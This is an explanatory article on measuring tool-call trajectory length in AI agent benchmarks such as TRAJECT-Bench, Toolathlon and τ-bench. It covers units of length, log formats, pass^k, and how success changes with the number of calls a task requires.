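# Evaluating tool-using AI agents when runs take different numbers of calls

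## What is a tool-call trajectory, and how is its length counted?

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command line, and responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next response. Companies use agents to repair code, handle bookings and analyse data. Benchmarks give an agent a set of tasks and count how many it completes.

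The number of tool requests an agent makes isn't fixed in advance. An easy task may need two and a hard one a hundred, and the same agent may solve the same task with six requests on one attempt and nine on the next. Evaluators who want to know more than whether the agent succeeded, such as whether it wasted effort or where it went wrong, therefore have to compare records of unequal length. To do that fairly, they need to agree on what a record contains and what counts as one unit of length, but they currently don't agree on either.

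### The agent loop and its log

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, write one run of an agent as a sequence:

τ = (p, t₁, r₁, o₁, …, tₙ, rₙ, oₙ, tₙ₊₁, y)

Here p is the prompt, each t is a stretch of reasoning text, each r is a request to a tool, each o is the tool's output, and y is the final answer. A tool call is the pair (r, o). The loop ends when the model calls a terminal tool, which produces the final answer, or when it reaches the maximum number of steps. The trajectory is the ordered record of the whole run, with its calls, arguments, results and messages.

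For example, a customer might ask an airline's AI agent to move a booking to a later flight. The task author's solution takes four calls: find the booking (A), read the fare rules (B), search for flights (C) and change the booking (D). The log of a run that follows this solution might look like this.

| Turn | Call ID | Tool | Arguments | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call_1 | A: find booking | reference K7QX2 | flight 212, 9 May, 08:10 | none |
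| 2 | call_2 | B: read fare rules | fare class M | changes allowed, fee 40 euros | none |
| 3 | call_3 | C: search flights | same route, 9 May, after 12:00 | flights 218 and 224 | none |
| 4 | call_4 | D: change booking | K7QX2 to flight 218 | confirmed | none |
| 5 | – | no call; message to the customer | – | – | – |

Below the table, the log would record that the run stopped because the agent finished. A turn is one model response, so this run has five turns but only four tool calls.

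Now suppose that the agent attempts the same task twice more, so that there are three runs to compare:

- Run 1 is A B C D and succeeds.
- Run 2 is A C B E C D and succeeds. E looks up the customer's loyalty status, which the task does not need, and the later C repeats the earlier one exactly, arguments included.
- Run 3 is A B C and fails. The agent lists the available flights and ends the run without changing the booking.

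The arguments are needed to tell that the two searches in Run 2 were identical. If one had used a different date, the extra search might have been sensible. The letters A B C in Run 3 also don't show why the run ended, since they would be the same if a limit of three calls had stopped it or the airline's server had crashed. A run can end because the agent finishes, it reaches a limit on turns, tokens, time or money, the software fails, or a person cancels it. A run stopped by a limit is called truncated, and its number of calls is only a lower bound on what the agent would have used.

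Some evaluators rerun a task after a crash. In *TraceBench*, a benchmark in which agents work out what changed in a simulated mechanical system, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) restarted every run ended by an infrastructure failure. That seems right when the fault lies outside the agent, but it works only if the log separates such faults from the agent's own.

### Calls, turns, messages, code, tokens and time

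*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines length as the number of iterations, each consisting of one thought, one action and the action's result. The paper covers 120 runs of three coding agents, with 2,822 iterations in total. Because each iteration has one action, counting turns gives nearly the same length as counting calls.

The unit used to count length matters a good deal when a model can request several tools in one response. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) counts messages and calls separately in a dataset of 1,170 synthetic runs in which an agent reads scientific literature and develops research ideas. About 97% of the model's responses contain at least one call, and those responses average 3.27 calls each, with a maximum of 13. The median run length is 134 messages, 100 tool calls or 32 turns, depending on the unit.

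A simple example shows where such gaps come from. A user asks which of three cities is warmest today. The agent can request all three weather reports in a single turn, request them one after another, or write one script that fetches all three. In this example, a model response takes one second and a weather lookup takes two. The prompt is 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a request is 50, a report is 100, the script is 100 and the answer is 50. The lookups run at the same time if the agent requests them in a single turn, but one after another inside the script.

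| Unit | Three parallel calls in one turn | One call per turn | One script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Turns | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| All messages, with the user's question | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Messages to the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens processed | 2,650 | 5,100 | 2,550 |
| Seconds | 4 | 10 | 8 |

All three runs obtain the same information and give the same answer. The parallel run has as many calls as the sequential run but half as many turns, the same number as the script. The token counts differ because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. In the parallel run, it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 150, then reads 1,450 and writes 50. In the sequential run, it reads the history four times, at 1,000, 1,150, 1,300 and 1,450 tokens.

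Call counts are least reliable when agents run scripts, because a single call can do any amount of work. Bendinelli and colleagues counted both how often each agent ran Python and how many Python statements it wrote. On tasks with little noise and direct answers, the agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro ran Python 39.0 times per task on average, against 23.1 for the one built on Claude Opus 4.6. But the Claude agent wrote more statements, 2,121 against 1,339. The Gemini agent made more calls and the Claude agent wrote more statements under all four of the study's main conditions. Each model ran in its own scaffold, so the difference in code per call may be due to the scaffold as much as to the model.

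Token counts are also ambiguous. The median run in Guo's dataset has 73,305 tokens of message text, or 110,815 when the arguments, tool descriptions and punctuation of the stored file are included. Both figures measure the size of a record. Bendinelli and colleagues instead add up everything the model reads and writes over the run, so their totals count the same history many times.

The right unit depends on the purpose. Turns track how often the model could react to new information, tokens track cost, and seconds track what a waiting user notices. Tool calls are the natural unit for comparing what an agent did with what a task needed, so "observed length" means the number of tool calls in a run unless we name another unit. Reporting both calls and turns lets readers spot parallel calls.

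### Invalid calls, repeated calls and reused identifiers

A count of calls depends on whether it includes requests that the scaffold cannot parse, requests that the tool rejects, and valid queries that return nothing. Bendinelli and colleagues count only well-formed calls. Iskandar and Gamez, whose agents searched server logs and team discussions for the causes of software faults, count malformed queries and queries with empty results but class them as not useful. The two rules may conflict less than they appear to, since a well-formed tool call can contain a malformed query. They could still give very different counts for an agent that often gets the call format wrong. If six of ten requests fail to parse, the run has a length of four under the first rule and ten under the second.

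It seems better to count every request and report the number of rejected ones separately. Leaving out rejected requests would make an agent look more efficient the more of them it made.

Exact repeats belong in the count for the same reason. Run 2 of the flight change has six calls, one of which is an exact repeat, and its observed length is six. Bendinelli and colleagues likewise count each execution of the same script as a separate call. However, their count of statements includes each version of a script only once, so rerunning an unchanged script raises the call count but not the statement count. Counting a repeat does not imply that it was wasteful, since a flight search repeated an hour later may well find new seats.

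Errors can also enter when an analyst reads the log. Software matches each result to the call that produced it using an identifier that both normally carry. Guo found that 723 of the 1,170 runs used some identifier more than once. These runs contained 8,464 repeat uses in all, and one identifier appeared 36 times. The identifiers were unique only among the calls of one response.

Suppose a scaffold restarts its numbering every turn, so all six calls in Run 2 have the identifier call_0. A program that builds one table of identifiers for the whole run overwrites the entry five times and keeps only the last call, D. It then attaches all six results to the booking change, and the analyst sees six results for a tool the agent used once. The program gives no warning because every result matches a call. Guo's audit lists no unmatched results, and its remedy is to match each result only against the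 batch of calls just before it. The runs are synthetic, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common identifier reuse is in the logs of working agents, but the matching error can happen in any log whose identifiers are unique only within a batch.

The same dataset contains 11 calls with no tool name, which would drop out of any count that goes tool by tool.

### Shared log formats

Bouzenia and Pradel had to write a separate parser for each of the three agents they studied. AutoCodeRover's output was only partly structured, so they detected its calls by searching the text for tool names. Several shared formats now save analysts some of this work.

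Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has the log format with the most complete information on why a run stopped. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the record of a run holds the messages, the events, any error that stopped the run, and earlier errors that led to a retry. If a limit stopped the run, the record gives the limit's type, value and a readable reason. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* also lists a separate event for a run that a limit kept from finishing. Inspect distinguishes total time from working time, which excludes most waiting for rate limits, retries or human input.

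UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn a log into a table with one row per run, per message or per event, so the choice of table determines what a row count measures. The record for each run has a field for the number of turns but none for the number of tool calls, which an analyst has to work out from the messages or events. The turn field covers only "top-level model generations", so it presumably excludes the responses of a helper agent inside the run.

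OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its conventions for generative AI define a record for each tool execution, with the tool's name, the call's identifier and the type of any error. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes arguments and results optional, and the default is to leave them out because they are bulky and may be sensitive. That is reasonable for a company handling customers' data, but a reader of a default log of Run 2 would see two flight searches and couldn't tell whether they were identical. In the document's example of a call and its result, the identifier in the result starts with a stray space, so it doesn't exactly match the one in the call.

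OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for a whole run's token totals, its error type and the reasons the model stopped generating text, though those reasons apply to single responses. None of the required or recommended fields records the number of calls or turns, or why the run ended. The conventions still had the status "Development" in April 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now redirects to a separate repository.

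The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is designed to record whole agent runs. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes it as a single file format for messages, tool executions and environment feedback, intended for both debugging and training. Harbor is a system for running coding-agent benchmarks, and Arize's *Importing ATIF trajectories* lists Claude Code, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex among the agents whose runs Harbor exports.

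According to the notes to a software package from the Go project, ATIF divides a run into steps, and a step may contain several tool calls, so steps and calls differ here too. In a sample log from Go, the call has an identifier but its result does not, so in a step with several calls, a reader would have to match results to calls by their order. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* notes that converting an ATIF file into another agent's native log may also drop system messages and details specific to the original agent.

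### Success rate, pass^k and required length

The success rate is the share of runs that reach the task's goal. With c successes in n runs, it is c/n, or 2/3 for the three flight-change runs. Benchmarks differ in what they count as reaching the goal. Iskandar and Gamez require a code change to pass all of a task's tests. Bouzenia and Pradel also require, for one of their three agents, that a person has judged the change equivalent to the developer's own.

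An agent that succeeds two times in three may still be too unreliable to use. The measure pass^k captures this: it is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k = p^k, so an agent with p = 0.8 has a pass^3 of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. With c successes in n recorded runs, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

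pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The flight-change runs form three pairs, and only the pair of Run 1 and Run 2 consists of successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/3. Squaring the observed success rate would give 4/9, which is too generous on average when the runs are few. For a whole benchmark, one computes pass^k for each task and then takes the mean over tasks.

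The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, whereas pass^k is the probability that all k do. For p = 0.8 and k = 3, pass@k is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. The label "pass_at_5" in UK AISI's documentation means pass@5, and reading it as pass^5 would make an erratic agent look dependable.

Neither the success rate nor pass^k accounts for length. To account for it, we need the required length, which is the number of calls a task is assumed to need. This number may come from an author's solution, a human's solution, successful runs or an exact search for the shortest solution, and these sources can disagree. For the flight change, the author's solution, A B C D, is the reference trajectory and gives a required length of four. But if the airline's system accepts a change from an agent that never read the fare rules, an exact search would return A C D, giving a required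 length of three. The author included B because a careful agent should check the rules first, and a search for the shortest solution doesn't take that judgement into account.

The required length is four. The observed lengths are four for Run 1, six for Run 2, and three for Run 3, the only run that failed.

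## How do benchmarks build tasks that need different numbers of calls?

Benchmarks determine the required number of calls in different ways, which provide different evidence about how many calls a task needs. Any error in that number also affects scores that compare an agent's calls with it. Some benchmarks set no required number and only check whether the agent reached a defined goal, by any route.

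### Four sources of a required length

Let L* be the smallest number of calls that solves a task. If someone runs an authored solution with L calls and confirms that it solves the task, then L* ≤ L, but a shorter solution may still exist.

A human's count gives the same kind of bound. It also shows that an ordinary person can find the route, which the task author's count can't show because the author already knows the answer. But people often use a different interface from the agent's. Someone on the airline's website might see the booking and the fare rules on one page, while an agent needs two calls to get them. People also take detours, so one person's count may be well above L*.

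Successful runs are a third source. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) used them to find a typical solution for each task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and software work. Lee pooled the successful runs of 22 models on each task and formed a consensus from the tools that appeared in more than half of those runs. In the flight change, the loyalty lookup E appears in only one of the two successful runs, so the consensus is A, B, C and D. If two more runs succeed with A C D, skipping the fare rules, B appears in only two of the four runs and drops out. The consensus then shrinks from four tools to three, although the task hasn't changed.

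Lee therefore doesn't claim that the consensus tools are necessary or sufficient. On 58% of tasks, pairs of successful runs shared, on average, more than 60% of the tools that either run used. The other tasks seem to have several quite different routes. The consensus also doesn't give a length, because it lists each tool once, however often the runs called it. The length of the shortest successful run, like that of an authored solution, is an upper bound on L*.

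Only an exhaustive search can prove that a length is the minimum. It tries every sequence of one call, then every sequence of two, and so on until a sequence reaches the goal. If each of the five tools in the flight change had one possible set of arguments, there would be 5 sequences of one call, 25 of two and 125 of three. The search would find no solution among the 30 sequences of one or two calls, and would then find A C D among the sequences of three.

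Such a search needs a rule about what the agent could know. Without one, it would find a one-call solution, D with flight 218 as the argument, because the booking system accepts the right flight number even if the agent guessed it. If every argument must come from the user's message or an earlier result, D needs the list of flights from C, and C needs the route and date from A, so the shortest solution is A C D.

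The proof holds only for the environment that the program searched, and the number of sequences to check grows very fast with their length. With 604 tools and one set of arguments for each, there are about 10³⁶ sequences of 13 calls. Exact search is therefore practical mainly in small simulated environments, or in ones whose structure lets the program rule out most sequences.

### TRAJECT-Bench: choosing the length first

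He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built *TRAJECT-Bench* by choosing the number of tools first and then writing tasks to fit. They drew the tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. They ran each tool with various arguments and discarded tools that failed or returned nothing useful. They rewrote vague descriptions using what the tools had returned. They also removed duplicates, such as several tools for searching flights, because a run that used a duplicate would not match the reference. They favoured tools with many parameters. This left 1,228 tools, from 70 for email to 258 for finance.

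The benchmark has two kinds of task. In a parallel task, no call depends on another. To build one, He et al. give a language model a type of task, such as finding suitable accommodation, along with the domain's tools and the number of tools to use, from three to more than ten. The model proposes a set of calls with all their arguments filled in. He et al. then pair each set with a simple and a hard wording of the user's request. The simple wording states directly what each tool should fetch, while the hard wording hints at it, for example by mentioning hotels with a good record instead of hotels sorted by review score. Automatic checks and human inspection follow.

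The simple and hard wordings of each request share the same reference trajectory. Claude 4 gave the correct final answer to 90.5% of the simple requests but only 51.7% of the hard ones, so tasks that require the same number of calls can differ greatly in difficulty.

Some of that gap may also arise because a hard wording can add requirements. In one travel task, the simple wording covers hotel reviews from Priceline, the languages that Booking.com supports and a list of cities for comparing living costs. The hard wording adds a summary of the pros and cons of central hotels, a check for gaps in language support and a short list of major cities. Both wordings have the same three reference calls, although an agent might reasonably make more to meet the hard request in full.

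The same example shows why someone needs to check an authored solution. Neither wording names a hotel, yet the reference call for reviews contains a hotel's identifier. That call returned an error, and the stored final answer states that there are no reviews. All three calls ran, but they don't solve the task. One example can't show how common this is among the benchmark's 2,000 parallel trajectories.

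In a sequential task, the calls form a chain in which later calls use earlier results. He et al. thought it would be difficult for a language model to propose a correct chain outright, so they first built a directed graph of the tools. An arrow runs from one tool to another when the first tool's output can serve as an input to the second. For example, a tool that lists airport codes has an arrow to a tool that looks up an airport by its code. People then wrote templates that follow the arrows, such as city to hotel location to hotel details, and specified which output fills which input. A language model turned each template into tasks with real names and values.

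There were typically five templates for each number of tools and five tasks for each template. With three to ten tools, that makes 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 tasks per domain, and six of the ten domains have that many. The benchmark has 2,000 simple parallel requests, 2,000 hard ones and 1,870 sequential ones. The total is 5,870, although the paper's text gives it as 5,670.

The graph also gives two measures of a task's length. The number of tools in the plan is the number of calls, and the number of tools on the longest path is the fewest turns in which an agent can make those calls. In the flight change, A supplies the fare class to B and the route and date to C, and C supplies the flight number to D. The task has four calls, but its longest path, A→C→D, has three. An agent that can make parallel calls could therefore finish them in three turns: A, then B and C together, then D. A parallel task with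 ten tools can take one turn of calls, while a chain of ten needs ten. TRAJECT-Bench includes only these two structures, not mixed ones like the flight change.

Some tool graphs use arrows differently. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents on long sequences of calls, draws an arrow whenever one tool followed another in a recorded run. Run 1 would give an arrow from B to C, even though the flight search uses nothing from the fare rules. Such a graph records what agents tend to do next, so we can't use it to determine which calls a task needs.

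Even a chain that follows real dependencies can include unnecessary calls. In one seven-call education template, the agent finds a learning resource, a speaker on its topic and the speaker's talks. It then looks up a word in Urban Dictionary, finds the Turkish translation, looks that up in Urban Dictionary too, and returns to the first tool for more resources on the talk's topic. The last call needs only that topic, which the agent has after the third call, so a student who just wanted related resources would need four calls. The other three are necessary only if the user wants the dictionary entries.

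In the main tests of TRAJECT-Bench, the model writes its whole plan in one response, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. It can name too many or too few tools, but it can't retry a failed call or change its plan after an unexpected result. The number of calls varies quite differently when an agent works in a live environment.

### Toolathlon and τ-bench: checking only the final state

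Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, describe Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use 604 tools across 32 applications, including calendars, online shops and databases. The tasks come from real websites or from the researchers' ideas of what users need. After a first round of writing, the team added tasks for important applications that had too few. Each task has its own script that checks the final state against a stored answer or against facts it fetches at the time, such as NVIDIA's current shareholders. The agent doesn't have to match a fixed sequence of calls, so one that reaches the right state in ten calls gets the same credit as one that needs forty.

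The number of calls depends heavily on the data the agent finds. About two thirds of the tasks start from a prepared state, such as a full inbox or a course with dozens of students. In one task, the agent has to find homework submissions in an inbox, run each student's Python file and enter a grade of 10 or 0. If ten students each sent one file, an agent might use three calls to read the requirements, the student list and the inbox, then ten calls each to download, run and grade the files, for a total of 33. If it runs all the files with a single command, it needs 24. With fifty students, the totals are 153 and 104. The instruction is the same in every case, so the number of calls required depends on the starting state and tools as well as the instruction.

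Vague instructions also add calls. In another task, the agent has to update a table of job candidates from their résumés, with special treatment for people who applied for closed positions. The instruction leaves out the table's format and where to find out which positions are open, so the agent has to look up both. A count based on the wording alone would miss those calls.

τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, also checks outcomes. The agent handles requests for a shop or an airline under a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. For each task, the authors record the calls that should change the database. The scoring program compares the final database with the one that those calls produce, and it checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires. For the flight change, the record would contain only D, because A, B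 and C merely read data. Treating the recorded calls as the required length would give one call instead of four.

The customer's replies also vary between runs, so the same agent may need more calls on one attempt than on another. This makes repeated runs especially useful, and Lee traces pass^k to this benchmark. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms domain in which the customer also has tools, such as phone settings. The customer must take some of the necessary actions, and a count of the agent's calls leaves these out. The telecoms tasks combine small faults into larger problems, so the designers can vary the number of actions while still judging the final state.

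These benchmarks go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, now lists both τ²-Bench Telecom and the newer τ³-Banking as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Princeton has paused adding new models to its *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard*. The top score in the original Toolathlon paper, 38.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents can do today.

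### Comparing lengths across benchmarks

Li, Cai and colleagues converted three datasets to a common format and counted the calls in successful reference sequences. The average was 3.16 for TOUCAN, a large collection of synthetic agent runs, 6.36 for TRAJECT-Bench and 13.48 for Toolathlon. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures, rounded. The two papers share several authors and probably the same processed data, so the second isn't an independent check.

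The common format puts the averages in the same unit, but each still depends on how its dataset was built. The TOUCAN average leaves out every run with only one call, so the full collection's average would be lower. The TRAJECT-Bench average is close to 6.5, which would be the mean if every length from three to ten were equally common, so it probably reflects the lengths He and colleagues chose more than what users typically need.

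Li, Zhao and colleagues compare benchmarks more broadly, using the average number of tool-calling turns that one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, took on each.

| Benchmark | Average tool-calling turns |
|---|---|
| ACEBench | 1.7 |
| BFCL v3, multi-turn tasks | 3.8 |
| LiveMCP-101 | 5.4 |
| LiveMCPBench | 5.6 |
| MCPUniverse | 7.5 |
| MCPMark | 18.5 |
| GAIA2 | 22.5 |
| Toolathlon | 26.8 |

Using a single model removes one source of variation, and the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by how the calls were counted. But these are observed lengths, and Li, Zhao and colleagues treat them only as a proxy for complexity. A benchmark could rank higher because its tasks need more steps or because Claude 4 Sonnet took more unnecessary steps on them. If the model tended to stop early, a hard benchmark could have short runs.

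Toolathlon has three averages: 26.8 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet, 20.2 turns for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 13.48 calls for successful sequences. The difference in units can't explain why the last is so low, because a tool-calling turn contains at least one call, so the first two averages would be the same or higher if they counted calls. The paper's abstract says the tasks need around 20 turns, which matches the figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Yet that model failed on more than 60% of its attempts, so its average appears to include many runs that didn't complete the task. The 20.2 figure measures how long the agent worked, and the number of turns the tasks need could be higher or lower.

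### Why successful runs understate the length of hard tasks

The figure of 13.48 has the opposite problem, because a task contributes to it only when an agent solves it. Suppose that a benchmark has three tasks whose solutions take 5, 15 and 40 calls, and that an agent attempts each of them ten times. It succeeds eight times on the first, four times on the second and never on the third. The average over successful runs is

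(8 × 5 + 4 × 15) / 12 ≈ 8.3 calls

while the average over the three tasks is 20. Averaging within each task first raises the estimate only to 10, because the third task still has no successful run to contribute.

More generally, let Lᵢ be the length of task i's solution and pᵢ the agent's success rate on it. With equal numbers of attempts, the average over successful runs tends towards

Σ pᵢLᵢ / Σ pᵢ = mean(L) + cov(p, L) / mean(p)

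When success rates fall as tasks get longer, the covariance is negative and the average is below the true mean. In the example, the covariance is −4.67 and the mean success rate is 0.4, so the average is 11.7 calls too low. If length and success were unrelated, the average would be unbiased. In TRAJECT-Bench, at least, accuracy falls as the number of tools rises.

An average over successful runs leaves out much of Toolathlon. Lee examined 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs each, and in 65% of them every run failed. Only 74 of the 108 tasks had at least three successful runs from all 22 models combined. The other 34, presumably among the hardest, contribute almost nothing to the average.

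Failed runs can't be used to work out how many calls a task requires, since an agent may fail after two calls or two hundred. It seems better to report the required number of calls for each task, with its source, and to mark the number as unknown when nobody has solved the task.

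## Are tasks that need more calls harder?

On most benchmarks, agents succeed less often on tasks that need more calls. But the decline rarely follows the simplest formula, and these tasks usually differ from shorter ones in other ways that affect success.

### The independent-error formula

Suppose that a task needs n calls, that each call goes wrong with probability e independently of the others, and that a single wrong call ruins the run. The probability of success is then

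P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 2%, an agent succeeds on 82% of tasks that need 10 calls, 36% of tasks that need 50 and 13% of tasks that need 100. Its success rate halves about every 34 calls. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for steps of reasoning, under the stated assumptions that steps fail independently and that the answer is correct only if every step is.

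Agents often violate the second assumption because they can repair mistakes. An agent that searches for flights on the wrong date can notice and search again. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the error rate in the formula becomes e(1 − r). With e = 2% and r = 75%, the chance of success over 50 calls rises from 36% to 78%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers 1,000 runs from four benchmarks, found incorrect steps in successful runs as well as failed ones. A run can therefore succeed without every step being right, although some of the incorrect steps may have been harmless rather than repaired.

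The formula also uses the same error rate for every call. In Toolathlon's homework task, for example, three initial calls come before three routine ones per student. If each initial call failed 5% of the time and each routine call failed 0.1% of the time, the agent would succeed 83% of the time with ten students and 74% of the time with fifty. The number of calls rises from 33 to 153, but the extra calls are routine.

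Finally, errors often share a cause. For example, an agent's calls to a file will tend to succeed or fail together, depending on whether it understands the file's format. In the extreme case, where each call has a 2% error rate but all the errors occur in the same runs, success over 50 calls is 98%, rather than the 36% expected if errors were independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague, then spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. One mistaken belief made all of those turns useless, whereas independent errors would almost never produce so many failures in a row.

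### A test on generated tasks

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, built a test that comes close to the formula's conditions. Their program, FuncBenchGen, generates functions with meaningless names and a task that requires a set number of them. The agent must find a target variable's value by working out which function's output feeds which other function. A function that receives a wrong input returns a random number instead of an error message, so the agent gets little warning of its mistake.

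The table compares observed success rates with those the formula predicts from each model's result at five calls. For example, GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of five-call tasks, so the formula predicts 0.725² = 52.6% for ten calls.

| Required calls | GPT-5 | Predicted | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Predicted | Qwen3-235B | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | – | 46.5% | – | 11.0% | – |
| 10 | 38.2% | 52.6% | 14.4% | 21.6% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
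| 20 | 15.0% | 27.6% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0.01% |

All three models do worse on longer tasks, but no single error rate per call fits any model's results. GPT-5's results imply an error rate of 6.2% per call at five calls and about 9% at ten and twenty. Its success rate falls between ten and twenty calls almost exactly as the formula predicts, so most of the departure from the formula is between five and ten.

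Qwen3 has the opposite pattern, with far more success on long tasks than the formula predicts, probably because each row averages over tasks that differ in structure and in the number of irrelevant functions. Suppose half the tasks have an error rate of 1% per call and half have 20%. Average success is 64% at five calls, from which the formula would predict 41% at ten, but the true average at ten is 51%. By then most of the hard tasks fail, but about 90% of the easy ones still succeed. The formula can therefore hold for every individual task and still be wrong for the benchmark's average.

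### Success by required length on three benchmarks

On TRAJECT-Bench's parallel tasks, every model that He and colleagues plotted scored lower as the number of tools in the reference grew, with the steepest drop between three and five tools. The score was exact match, which requires the agent to name exactly the tools in the reference but ignores the arguments. Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up fairly well on longer tasks, while the scores of o4-mini and Kimi-k2 fell sharply beyond seven tools.

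He et al. conclude that the main bottleneck is the move from short to mid-length tasks. The independent-error formula also predicts that exact match falls fastest at first, but for a strong model the difference would be too small to notice. Claude 4's overall exact match of 84.6% on simple requests corresponds to an error rate of about 2.5% per tool. At that rate, exact match would fall by 4.6 points from three tools to five and by 4.3 points from five to seven. A clear bend at five tools would need another explanation, such as differences between the tasks themselves, since each length has its own set.

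Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *TOOLMATH* by also testing models without any tools. They turned the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems into Python tools. They then counted each problem's logical hops, the steps that have to come one after another. Steps that could run in parallel count as one hop, so this count is closer to the length of the longest path through a task than to its number of calls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two older models.

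| Logical hops | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no tools | 88 | 83 | 86 | 68 | 45 | 40 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with the required tools | 88 | 82 | 83 | 72 | 60 | 33 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, with the required tools | 84 | 82 | 78 | 68 | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, with the required tools, hard problems | 40 | 60 | 62 | 54 | 59 | 77 | 69 |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy falls by about as much without tools as with them, at least up to seven hops. Without tools it makes no calls, so the decline can't come from errors in calling tools. Problems with more hops are simply harder mathematics. (The last column deserves little weight. All its values on the main set are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they rest on seven problems.)

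The bottom row supports the same conclusion. Choi et al. put a problem in the hard set if the tools their program extracted never led to a validated solution, and then wrote new tools for it by hand. Qwen's accuracy on these problems doesn't fall with the number of hops and may even rise, so extra hops add little difficulty once every problem has been selected to be hard.

ToolMATH is a weak test of how well recent models handle long chains of calls. Given the required tools, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 all answer at least 98% of the main set correctly. GPT-5 calls a tool on only 3.9% of those problems, because it can usually work out the answer without one.

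*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to act on websites. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites, such as a shop and a mail service. Each task has one correct item to find, and a program constructs the shortest route to completing the task. The steps on that route are meaningful actions, such as searching or opening an item, rather than single clicks. The table shows how often three agents had the correct item open before they committed to a final action, not whether they then completed the task.

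| Steps on the shortest route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 87 | 85 | 87 | 90 | 95 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 97 | 93 | 95 | 81 | 82 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 72 | 74 | 83 | 75 | 67 | 60 | 51 | 53 | 68 | 45 |

Tasks with longer routes are generally harder, but nine-step tasks are easier than five-step tasks for Claude and GPT-5.4 and about as easy for Qwen. The formula is also far off here. From Qwen's 72% success rate on one-step tasks, it predicts 4% on ten-step tasks, but Qwen achieved 45%. This is presumably partly because an agent that opens the wrong item can go back and try another.

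### What else changes as tasks get longer

The structure of each WebStep task is known, so it's possible to see why the longer tasks are harder. Many tasks contain decoys, items that look like the correct one in a list and differ from it only on their detail pages. Qwen3.5 found the correct item 78% of the time with one decoy and 51% of the time with three. But the shortest route on comparison tasks includes opening up to two decoys before the correct item, so adding decoys also lengthens the route. The results by route length therefore partly measure the effect of decoys.

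With three decoys, Claude and GPT-5.4 succeeded about 90% as often as they did with one, so decoys explain less of their decline. They may have had more trouble with any task that required opening detail pages. Claude succeeded on 88% of those tasks and on 95% of the tasks it could solve from the list alone.

Irrelevant tools can have a similar effect. Maekawa et al. found that all their models did much worse when irrelevant functions could accept the outputs of relevant ones. Extra tools therefore matter most when they look as though they fit. The effect was smaller in ToolMATH, where adding the 50 most similar tools changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by between −4 and +7 points on problems with two to seven hops. Choi and colleagues argue that similar tools do more harm on problems with many hops, but this claim depends heavily on results from the groups with the fewest problems.

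Dependence between calls is harder to isolate. On TRAJECT-Bench, Claude 4's exact match is 84.6% on simple parallel tasks and 81.9% on sequential ones, while Kimi-k2's is slightly higher on sequential tasks, at 82.1% against 81.5%. The gap in final answers is larger, with Claude 4 scoring 90.5% on parallel tasks and 81.3% on sequential ones, and Kimi-k2 scoring 90.2% and 83.3%. The two kinds of task make different requests, so dependence may not explain all of this gap. But in the main test the model plans all its calls at once, so a wrong early result can't affect its later calls. In a live run it could, and dependence would probably lower scores more.

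FuncBenchGen varies how calls depend on one another while keeping the number of calls fixed. Success fell sharply as the longest chain of dependent calls grew. But Maekawa and colleagues also report that more sequential structures were easier. A task in which one call needs several earlier results may be harder than a plain chain of the same length.

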